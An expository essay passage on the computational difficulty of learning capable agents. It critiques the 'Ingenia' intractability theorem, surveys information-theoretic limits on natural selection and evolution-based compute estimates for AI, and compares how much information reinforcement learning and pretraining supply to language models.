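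A model may not need written steps once it has learned from them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning through Internalization* that a simplified one-layer transformer can first learn a sparse parity with written steps, then learn to compute the answer directly as training removes the steps one at a time. The network could represent the direct solution from the start, but finding it from final answers alone is computationally hard. In related experiments on tracking the state of a counter, models that had internalized more of the steps did worse on inputs from a different distribution.

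### When data are enough but computation is not

Sparse parity shows a gap between the data needed and the computation needed. About k log2 n examples are enough to determine the answer, but learners limited to statistical queries need computation of order n^k. Gaussian elimination closes most of this gap when the labels are noiseless, but researchers believe that no algorithm can when the labels are noisy, even if very few of them are wrong. Edelman and colleagues give the conjectured number of steps for noisy parity as at least n^(ck), for some constant c above zero. Michael Alekhnovich stated a conjecture of this kind in 2003, and several encryption schemes depend on it, but nobody has proved it. Barak and colleagues found that their networks also learned parities with noisy labels, so gradient descent may be less wasteful on this problem than the comparison with Gaussian elimination suggests.

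Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, derived such gaps from a more standard assumption. They assume only that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, solves the satisfiability problem for logical formulas. Earlier results for learners that may output any kind of predictor relied on assumptions from cryptography or about average-case problems.

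They construct a learning problem in which each target function contains one hidden formula. The function returns 0 on most inputs. When the input consists of the hidden formula and a position i, the function returns the ith bit of an error-correcting encoding of a solution to the formula. One example of this kind reveals the formula, so a learner with unlimited time can solve it and predict all other labels. A learner that sees enough of these examples can decode the solution from their labels without solving the formula.

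A constant number of examples is enough if time is unlimited, and a number proportional to n is enough to learn quickly. If satisfiability takes exponential time, as many computer scientists believe, then learning takes exponential time when the number of examples is below some fixed fraction of n. In that case, a constant-factor increase in data can reduce the computation from exponential to roughly proportional to n.

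This lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, whereas the statistical query bound covers only learners that use averages. But the new bound depends on an unproven assumption, and its functions are artificial, since each one hides the solution to a hard puzzle in its labels. It shows that the amounts of data and computation needed can differ greatly for some learnable problems, but not that finding useful agents is one of those problems. A disputed argument about human-like AI uses NP-hardness to support that kind of claim.

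## A proposed proof that learning human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from examples of human behavior. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. But the theorem concerns learning from arbitrary data, and they don't show that human behavior is one of the hard cases.

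### The AI-by-Learning problem

Dr. Ingenia's data are pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it. A situation s is a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be, and a behavior is a string of m bits. Ingenia can repeatedly sample pairs from a distribution D. A subset B_s of all possible behaviors B counts as human-like in situation s.

Ingenia has to find a program of at most K bits, where K is the available memory. In a random situation, the program must choose a human-like behavior with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The learning method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

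For example, suppose n = 100, there are 1,024 possible behaviors, and a quarter of them are human-like in any situation. If ε and δ are both 1/n^2, the program needs to be right only 25.01% of the time, and the method can fail in 9,999 out of 10,000 runs.

Real engineers have a harder task than Ingenia, whose data contain no errors or sampling bias. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist in Ingenia's case, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that human cognition is a form of computation. They conclude that the difficulty of AI-by-Learning is a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from real data.

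### The reduction

The proof is a reduction, a procedure for solving one problem using a solver for another. If a fast solver for problem Y would provide a fast solver for problem X, and X has no fast solver, then Y has none either.

NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, including satisfiability.

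Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a size limit k and can draw samples, each an n-bit string labeled 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the solver must determine which is true. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard, settling a question that had been open for about three decades.

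Suppose somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each string as a situation and its label as the human-like behavior, and setting K equal to k. They would run the method repeatedly, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the one with the best score. If δ(n), the chance that a run succeeds, is 1/10,000, about 46,000 runs give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds.

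If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find one that beats 50%. If none exists, no program within the size limit can beat 50% by a detectable margin. The best score therefore shows which case applies, and the procedure takes polynomial time. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would thus solve every problem in NP quickly.

To conclude that no such method exists, one has to assume that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time, even by methods that make random choices. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes both as widely believed but unproven. Hirahara's NP-hardness result doesn't depend on either conjecture.

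### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but differs greatly from a human mind. They expect rigorous tests to always expose the difference. They also argue that anyone who claims human-level AI is inevitable must have a tractable procedure for building it, and the theorem rules out such a procedure.

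They extend the argument to individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, since each must handle an unlimited range of situations. Building the parts separately would not help, because a fast way to build and combine all of them would be a fast way to build the whole, which the argument rules out.

Their claim that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations is weaker than it sounds. A system that errs in only 1% of all possible 100-bit situations is wrong in about 10^28 of them. The theorem's standard is a success rate, which a system can easily meet while making that many errors.

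### The distribution of human behavior

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses D in two senses. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behavior, but their proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The reduction gives the learning method whatever samples come with the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and these may look nothing like human behavior. A method that learns well from human behavior could fail on these samples, and the reduction would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

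The proof shows that, given the complexity assumption, no fast method can learn from every distribution of this kind within the size limit. Guerzhoy notes that researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

NP-hardness applies to a whole class of problems, and particular members of the class may be easy. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly solve any formula whose conditions each have two parts, such as "x or y". If x is false, y must be true, which may settle another variable, and the computer only has to follow these chains. To show that a particular formula is hard, one has to examine that formula.

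Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about people. One could replace "human behavior" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" and conclude that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this in 2012 and got most images right, while random guessing would get one in a thousand.

A defender could reply that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. This reply doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, in which the same substitution would make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a task that is easy for images of any size.

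To repair the proof, one would first have to define "human-like" mathematically. Human behavior has a lot of structure. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images are structured too. Van Rooij and colleagues emphasize that the distribution D must be efficient to sample, but this rules out very little. It allows gibberish and behavior produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse.

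Another possible repair is to find a part of human behavior that can't be learned. People can carry out algorithms, including encryption, and predicting the result without the key may be impossible. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help much. People have limited working memory and often write down intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from, as with parity. Many of the algorithms people use also exist as computer code, which the training data can include. Leaving the key out of the data does make prediction impossible, but for an uninteresting reason, and a system can still behave like a person encrypting a message if it chooses its own key.

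A proof about human behavior would also have to account for the learner's inductive bias. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs because their bias suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias that suits human behavior as a whole, but no theorem rules out such a bias.

These objections undermine the claim to a lower bound. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to learn from arbitrary distributions makes it harder. Nobody has shown that Ingenia's task is no harder overall. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable.

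Like any bound for a single problem, a bound for the single distribution of human behavior would also be trivial, because one possible method prints a suitable program without looking at any data. A meaningful bound needs a family of possible human behaviors and a proof that no fast method can learn all of them.

### The limit on program size

In the hard cases of Hirahara's theorem, a perfect program, if one exists, computes the parity of some of the input bits, so Gaussian elimination can quickly find a rule that fits the data. Hirahara explains that the hard part is deciding whether such a rule can fit into a program of the required size.

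Listing which of the n bits count toward the parity takes n bits, and a short fixed program can use that list to compute the parity. So if K is slightly larger than n, elimination solves every AI-by-Learning problem that the reduction produces from Hirahara's hard cases. The proof requires an agent whose entire program is shorter than the description of one situation. Real models are far larger. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, while a text of a million tokens takes about 17 million bits if each token is one of about 130,000 possible tokens.

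Van Rooij and colleagues note that Ingenia can buy more memory and so increase K. For these cases, doing so would remove the difficulty.

Other NP-hardness results for learning also depend on what the learner may output. Hirahara cites a proof by Leonard Pitt and Valiant that learning a rule with a fixed number of terms, such as "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)", is NP-hard if the learner must output a rule of the same form. But the example rule is equivalent to eight conditions that must all hold, such as "a or c or e". A learner that may output a list of conditions can start with every condition of up to three parts and cross out each one that a positive example violates. With 100 variables there are at most about 8 million conditions, so this is easy for a computer. Engineers who train neural networks similarly don't need the smallest network that fits the data.

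Learning from arbitrary distributions is probably still intractable without the size limit, but the proof would need a stronger assumption. Hirahara describes an earlier result with Mikito Nanashima that if problems in NP are easy on average, then learning is feasible for every distribution a small circuit can sample, provided the learner may output a larger program than the shortest one. They have also shown that an efficient form of inductive inference is feasible under the same condition. P ≠ NP doesn't rule this condition out, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on average.

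Cryptographic assumptions do imply that some functions are unlearnable, however large the learner's program is. Most researchers accept these assumptions because modern encryption depends on them, but they are unproven. No one has proved even that the existence of problems that are hard on average implies the existence of one-way functions, as Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*. The distributions shown to be unlearnable under these assumptions are also typically built from ciphers, which again raises the question of whether human behavior resembles them.

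### How much data and time

Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human-level complexity would require astronomical amounts of time and samples. The claim about samples does not follow. Suppose each situation has one right behavior and some program of at most 1,000 bits always chooses it. Fewer than 2^1001 programs are that short, so about 70,000 examples are enough to be 99% sure that every program that fits them all is at least 99% accurate. In general, the number of examples grows only in proportion to K. As with the guess-and-check learner, the difficulty is finding a program that fits.

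The claim about time also needs more than NP-hardness, which concerns how the computation grows with n and gives no minimum for any particular n. For example, a method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps takes exponential time but needs only 1,024 steps when n = 10,000. Ruling out polynomial time also does not prove that the time must be exponential, which requires a stronger assumption.

### Later restatements

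Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the theorem as an established result and add that the sun will die before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence. The 2024 proof contains no calculation that supports this timescale. Such a calculation would require a value of n and a specific minimum number of steps.

The article doesn't respond to Guerzhoy's critique, although the critique had been public since 2024 and appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof.

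In their preprint, van Rooij and Guest wrote that AI systems can't possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way. The published version says, more cautiously, that they can't realistically do so in a reliable way across domains. A footnote in the preprint also acknowledges that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on well-defined tasks. The published claim is narrower and easier to reconcile with existing systems, but the theorem doesn't support it any better. The problems used in the proof have only two possible behaviors, 0 and 1, and they don't represent the variety of domains people deal with.

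Much of the article's argument does not depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest point out that tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them, and that a system that predicts human behavior likewise need not explain how people think. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, whether or not human behavior is learnable.

### What the performance of AI systems can show

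No AI system's performance can refute the theorem itself. The theorem is that every fast method fails on some distribution, and a method that succeeds on human data may still fail on other distributions.

The performance of existing AI systems is relevant to the further claim that they fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which counts only behavior. If the situation is a piece of text and the behavior is the next token a person wrote, language models do far better than chance. Text is only part of human behavior, but van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language as well.

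They discount such successes by arguing that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests have found real differences between AI systems and people, though the studies they cite tested systems from 2023 or earlier. The theorem did not predict those particular differences, since it gives no error rate for any particular system. If they treat every success as a sign that the test was too easy, no result could count against their claim.

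They are right that good performance is not the same as human-like behavior. The AI model that solved the problem behind Kerger's bound on optimization without gradients did something very few people could do, so its success is poor evidence that it behaves like a typical person. But an agent that only has to reach a quality threshold can do so in ways no person would. Even a valid proof that human behavior is unlearnable would therefore not give a lower bound on the computation needed to find a capable agent.

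Guerzhoy also argues against any claim that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language. A physical process on Earth produced people, so if the task is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. A third possibility is that producing humans was an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. Human evolution shows that a search without a designer can find agents with human abilities, and the number of organisms and generations it took gives an upper bound on the trials that such a search needs. Evolution doesn't show that learning from human data takes little computation, because it took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms.

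## Natural selection as a search process

Natural selection is the only search known to have produced agents with human abilities without help from agents that already had them. Its candidates are genomes, and their score is fitness, the number of offspring an organism leaves compared with the population average. It uses scores and no gradients, so it is a form of black-box optimization.

### The cost of selection

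In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant, or allele, with a better one. Suppose a fraction x of the population carries the better allele, and in each generation a fraction s of the others die because they lack it. These deaths are a fraction s(1 − x) of the population, while x grows by about s × x(1 − x). Each small increase dx therefore requires the deaths of a fraction dx/x of the population, and the total from a starting frequency x0 up to 1 is ln(1/x0) times the population size. This total does not depend on s, because weaker selection spreads the same deaths over more generations.

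For an allele that starts in one of every 10,000 individuals to replace its alternative, the total number of deaths from selection must reach 9.2 times the population size. If the population can lose 10% of its members to selection each generation, the replacement takes 92 generations. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Haldane estimated that a replacement typically takes 300 generations.

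Motoo Kimura converted this cost into bits in 1961. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (Carvajal-Rodríguez, 2024) credits him as one of the first to treat selection as a way of acquiring information. Without selection, an allele at frequency x0 takes over the population with probability x0, so its takeover corresponds to log2(1/x0) bits. In the example, that is 13.3 bits, or 0.14 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that evolution had accumulated about 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago.

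Robert Worden's 1995 "speed limit" restricts how fast the genetic information expressed in an organism's traits can grow. The limit is typically a few bits per generation for the whole organism, and a fraction of a bit for any one part, such as the brain. Worden concluded that human and chimpanzee brains differ by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design information.

David MacKay showed in 2003 that recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, can make selection much faster. In his model, a genome has G sites, fitness is the number of good sites, and the better half of the offspring survive. Average fitness rises by about one good site per generation with mutation alone, but can rise by on the order of √G with recombination. For example, if two parents differ at 5,000 sites, the number of good alleles their children inherit at those sites has a standard deviation of 35, and keeping the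 better half raises the average by about 28.

### A general bound

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a bound that holds with or without recombination. They imagine rerunning evolution many times from the same start, both with selection and without it. A state x lists the frequency of every genotype, and ψ(x) and φ(x) are the probabilities that the population ends up in x with and without selection, respectively. The information selection has accumulated is D = Σ ψ(x) log2(ψ(x)/φ(x)). If selection always fixes one particular nucleotide at each of n sites and leaves the rest to chance, D is about 2n bits, because DNA has four nucleotides.

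The cost of selection in one generation is C = Σ x_g w_g log2 w_g, where x_g is the frequency of genotype g and w_g is its fitness relative to the average. C is zero if all genotypes are equally fit. The bound is

ΔD ≤ k × N × C,

where ΔD is the information gained in one generation, N is the population size, and C is averaged over the states the population might be in. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

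The proof counts choices of parents. A generation of N asexual offspring involves N independent choices, and selection shifts the probabilities for each choice by C bits, so together the choices can shift the next state by at most N × C bits. The gain can be smaller because some of that shift may affect only the route the population takes and not where it ends up. The information in genomes or visible traits can never exceed D.

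In a population of 1,000 asexual organisms, half with a relative fitness of 1.1 and half with 0.9, C is 0.0072, so the population can gain at most 7.2 bits in that generation. Hledík and colleagues give an example scaled to humans, with N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, the limit is 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. By their formula for weak selection, C = 0.03 corresponds to a fitness variance of 0.042, or a standard deviation of about 20%, but they report a variance of 0.018. They doubt that evolution ever sustained such a rate, because some selection was strong and some was later reversed.

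Kimura's and Worden's limits lacked the factor N, which a population can exploit only when selection is weak. Suppose a new allele appears in one of 100 individuals. If only its carrier reproduces, the allele takes over in a single generation. The gain is log2 100 = 6.6 bits and C is also 6.6, so the population gains one bit per unit of cost, although the bound allows 100. All 100 choices of parent fell on the same individual, so 99 of them added nothing. Under weak selection, small biases in many choices add up instead of repeating one another, and the gain approaches N bits per unit of cost.

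Selection must also keep acting to maintain information, because mutation erodes it. For a site with two alleles, strong selection maintains about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, and weak selection maintains up to N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)), where μ is the mutation rate per site and N is the population size. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining sites, a mutation rate of 0.0005 and a 1% fitness advantage for each good allele. The population maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 per generation, or about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. This is close to the weak-selection limit of 74,000 and far above the strong-selection value of 1,400.

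Each site held only 0.088 bits, meaning it had the good allele about 67% of the time. A blind search would need more than 10^26 random genomes to find one with that many good alleles. The simulated population settled at that level within 5,000 generations, or 200,000 organisms.

### Targets that selection can't find quickly

Every good allele in that simulation raised fitness by itself. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when partial progress does not raise fitness. In its basic model, a gene performs a new function if it differs from an ideal sequence in no more than a given fraction of positions, and all other sequences are equally fit. The population is asexual, and each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises.

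A random DNA sequence matches the ideal sequence in about a quarter of positions. If a sequence needs more matches than that to function, random mutation tends to carry the population away from the target. The expected time to reach the target then grows exponentially with sequence length, compared with only polynomially if a quarter is enough.

For a gene of 1,000 nucleotides that must match a target in half its positions, the solution density is about 10^−64, and the expected search takes about 10^65 generations. Bacteria have had at most 10^14 generations. Even 10^24 separate populations searching for that long would succeed with a probability of only about 10^−27. Starting a few mutations outside the target doesn't remove the exponential growth, because most populations move away from the target before they reach it. Recombination doesn't remove it either. Chatterjee and colleagues say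 it shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length.

The result changes if something keeps supplying new starting sequences near the target. Gene duplication can do this, since a spare copy of a working gene is free to change. If the copy is two mutations away from a new function in a gene of 1,000 nucleotides, the chance that its first two mutations are the right ones is about 1 in 4.5 million, so millions of fresh copies are enough to find the function, even without selection. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process and suggest that evolution solves new problems efficiently when it has already solved similar ones.

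Some functions are common enough to find by chance. David Bartel and Jack Szostak isolated a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, from a pool of about 10^15 random sequences.

Rewarding every step doesn't guarantee a fast search either. Suppose a genotype has three sites and fitness rises along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation. A population that always takes the smallest available improvement passes through all eight, even though a single mutation could take it from the first to the last. With 20 sites, the same construction takes 1,048,575 steps.

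Artem Kaznatcheev proved much stronger results in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). Some fitness landscapes have a single peak and an uphill path to it from everywhere, yet a population that adopts one beneficial mutation at a time needs exponentially many steps to reach the peak, even if it always adopts the best mutation available. On more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak, meaning a genotype that no single mutation improves. This result assumes that no fast algorithm exists for a class of local search problems called PLS, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It holds even when each site's contribution to fitness depends on only two other sites.

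These are worst-case results, and biologists don't know how often real landscapes resemble the hard ones. Chatterjee's exponential times arise because nothing guides the search outside the target, while Kaznatcheev's come from interactions between sites. Neither result shows that intelligence lies on such a landscape.

### The evolution anchor

In a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra expressed the upper bound from evolution as an amount of computation. The report forecast when it would become affordable to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The evolution anchor was the largest of its six estimates of the computation required, while another included only the computation in one human lifetime.

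Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) explain how Cotra made the estimate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Animals have had neurons for roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one was comparable to a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP. The research group Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as two seconds of evolution by Cotra's estimate.

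An earlier estimate, in Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), assumed 10^25 neurons alive at once, about 10^24 of them in insects. They calculated that a computer would have to sustain between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. That is about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, though their listed inputs imply a low end nearer 3 × 10^41.

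Critics objected that counting neurons leaves out the animals' environment, which evolution had without having to simulate it. How much computation this adds depends on the detail required. Ahuja and Schmidt found that running the hardware for a Minecraft-like world throughout the period adds only 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a simulation of the atmosphere 4 × 10^29. One critic's rough estimate for simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom was 10^60. Doubling Cotra's total seems enough for a fairly rich environment between these extremes, since the extra 10^25 FLOP per second would provide 20 billion operations per second for every square meter of the Earth's surface.

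Ege Erdil's *Do Anthropic Considerations Undercut the Evolution Anchor* proposes a ceiling based on energy. Given the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, the energy the Earth radiates would allow at most about 10^47 erasures per year, or 10^56 over a billion years. Erdil then takes off about eleven orders of magnitude because a FLOP takes many erasures, brains run far above the minimum energy, the Earth is warmer than the calculation assumes, and evolution used little of the energy. The result is 10^45 FLOP, which Erdil considers large enough to be safe. The 10^56 figure is a physical limit, but the deductions that reduce it to 10^45 are rough guesses.

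Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this by assuming that evolution turned energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body or brain does. They report ceilings of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. But the Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years, which would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the efficiency of a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts. Their lower figures must therefore depend on other large reductions. Allowing 1% or less of the energy for evolution, as Erdil does, brings the total back to around 10^45 FLOP.

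| Basis of the estimate | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Neurons, nematode-like average (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Neurons, all animals, several levels of detail (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Earth's energy, with deductions (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Earth's energy at human efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |
| Every atom simulated | 10^60 |

None of these is a lower bound, because a better method than evolution may need far less. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways evolution was wasteful as a search for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Larger brains also used more energy and took longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. They think an engineer could avoid much of this waste, but can't say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25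 orders of magnitude.

Modern training also divides its computation differently. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the most effective known way to use a compute budget is to train one large model, whereas an evolution-like search would split it among millions of small ones. Backpropagation also provides a full gradient using about as much computation as scoring a model three times, an advantage that natural selection never had.

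### The forecast in 2026

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, and the overall forecast centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the forecast's main error to underestimating the growth of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Most of the difference came from algorithms, whose efficiency grew by a factor of about 3 a year rather than the assumed 1.3. With the measured rates, a later version of the model predicts human-level AI around 2030.

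The choice of anchors mattered much less, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The error in the forecast is therefore little evidence for or against the figure of 10^41. But faster growth would mean reaching that figure sooner. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. From there, effective compute would take about 32 years to reach 10^41 at the rate Cotra assumed, but only about 17 at the measured rate. If the measured rate continued, training runs would pass even the evolution anchor around 2038.

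### Luck

Even with a perfect count of neurons, the upper bound could be too low, because evolution on Earth may have been lucky to produce human-level intelligence. If each planet with life has probability q of producing it, the expected computation is the computation for one attempt divided by q, as in blind search. The fact that humans exist may be very weak evidence about q. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one in which only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both, everyone who asks how likely evolution was to succeed lives on a planet where it did.

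Philosophers disagree about how little our having evolved tells us about which universe we are in. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that its ancestors evolved, so this observation favors neither universe. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence favors hypotheses with more observers. It makes the first universe more probable by a factor of about 10^1000, enough to overwhelm almost any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no data.

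Without that second assumption, the useful evidence comes from events that observers didn't need in order to exist. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved tool use and complex learning outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. So it doesn't seem to take extraordinary luck for a fairly clever animal to evolve from one with a simple nervous system. But that ancestor already had neurons, which may have been hard to evolve, and only one lineage has reached human-level intelligence.

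Erdil also draws evidence from the timing of evolution, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which intelligence requires several hard steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, each step and the habitable time left afterward have the same average length. The Earth has hundreds of millions of years left, while the transition from apes to humans took only a few million, so that transition was probably not a hard step. This is not conclusive, since a hard step that averages 500 million years would still finish within five million about 1% of the time.

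The same model limits how much computation must be added to account for luck. With n hard steps, the chance of finishing all of them grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. Erdil supposes ten hard steps and a chance of one in 10^20 that a planet completes them in ten billion years. Repeating the whole history on new planets would take about 10^20 attempts, but a single run 100 times as long would have roughly even odds, because 100^10 = 10^20. The long run needs far less computation because it keeps each step once it has happened. With two hard steps, the run would have to be 10^10 times as long instead of 100 times, and with one step, 10^20 times as long.

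The implications for AI also depend on which steps in evolution were hard. If luck was needed for the origin of life or of complex cells, that doesn't make an intelligent machine harder to build, because engineers don't have to repeat those steps.

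## Reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model

Unlike evolution, which had no capable agents to learn from, engineers today usually start from a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict a vast amount of human text. They then improve it by reinforcement learning (RL). In the most common form, the model receives a problem and writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program returns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

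Each attempt is sampled from the model, so the solution density p for a given problem is the model's success rate on it. A base model that solves a problem one time in ten is a far better starting point than random text, which would essentially never solve it. Researchers disagree about how much a given amount of RL computation can improve such a model.

### Bits per attempt

If a model's success rate is p, a pass/fail reward carries H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits on average, which reaches its maximum of one bit only at p = 1/2. If the problem has a single right answer and the training data include it, the model receives log2(1/p) bits instead.

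| Success rate | Bits from a pass/fail reward | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 20 |

The less capable a model is, the more it learns from being shown a correct answer and the less it learns from a reward. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts must improve its success rate 10,000-fold to reach 1%, and even then a pass-or-fail reward carries less than a tenth of a bit of information on average. Common training methods compare the rewards from several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if all the rewards are the same. With eight attempts and a success rate of 0.1%, all eight fail 99.2% of the time.

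Attempts can also be very long. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information RL and pretraining supply per token. Early in pretraining, each token of text can supply up to about 16 bits, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Once the model predicts text well, this falls to about 3 bits. In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets one reward. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, which gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a model uses about a million tokens to attempt a software task that takes a person an hour or two. By these figures, RL supplies 30,000 to 3 million times less information per token than pretraining.

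Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which by his estimate has about 10^12 weights and trained on about 10^13 tokens. At about 30 bits per weight, the model has 3 bits of storage per training token. But the measured capacity of trained language models is roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so such a model could keep only 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token. That is still at least 2,000 times the most that RL can supply per token when each attempt is 10,000 tokens long.

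Ord cautions that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He adds that a reward giving partial credit can carry more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits how broadly RL improves a model, not how good the model can get at the tasks it practices. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made an agent worse at learning another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody deliberately chose. If Ord is right, a model trained mostly by RL should surprise its makers with new abilities less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did. The information count doesn't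 establish this hypothesis, because a model could in principle use a few bits to learn a habit that helps with many tasks, such as checking its work.

### Few bits, aimed at the task

RL can noticeably improve a language model within a few dozen updates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is thousands of times less efficient than pretraining. The usual explanation is that RL provides few bits of information, but those bits are relevant to the task. The reward depends only on whether the model solves the problem, whereas pretraining scores the model on every token, and most tokens have little to do with its ability to solve that kind of problem.

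*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) states the argument more exactly. If a model makes k attempts at a problem, the rewards carry at most k bits, and everything else in the attempts is noise. But the noise varies between attempts and tends to cancel out, while whatever leads to success is rewarded repeatedly. A model trained to imitate a worked solution has no signal for which parts matter, so it has to learn all of them.

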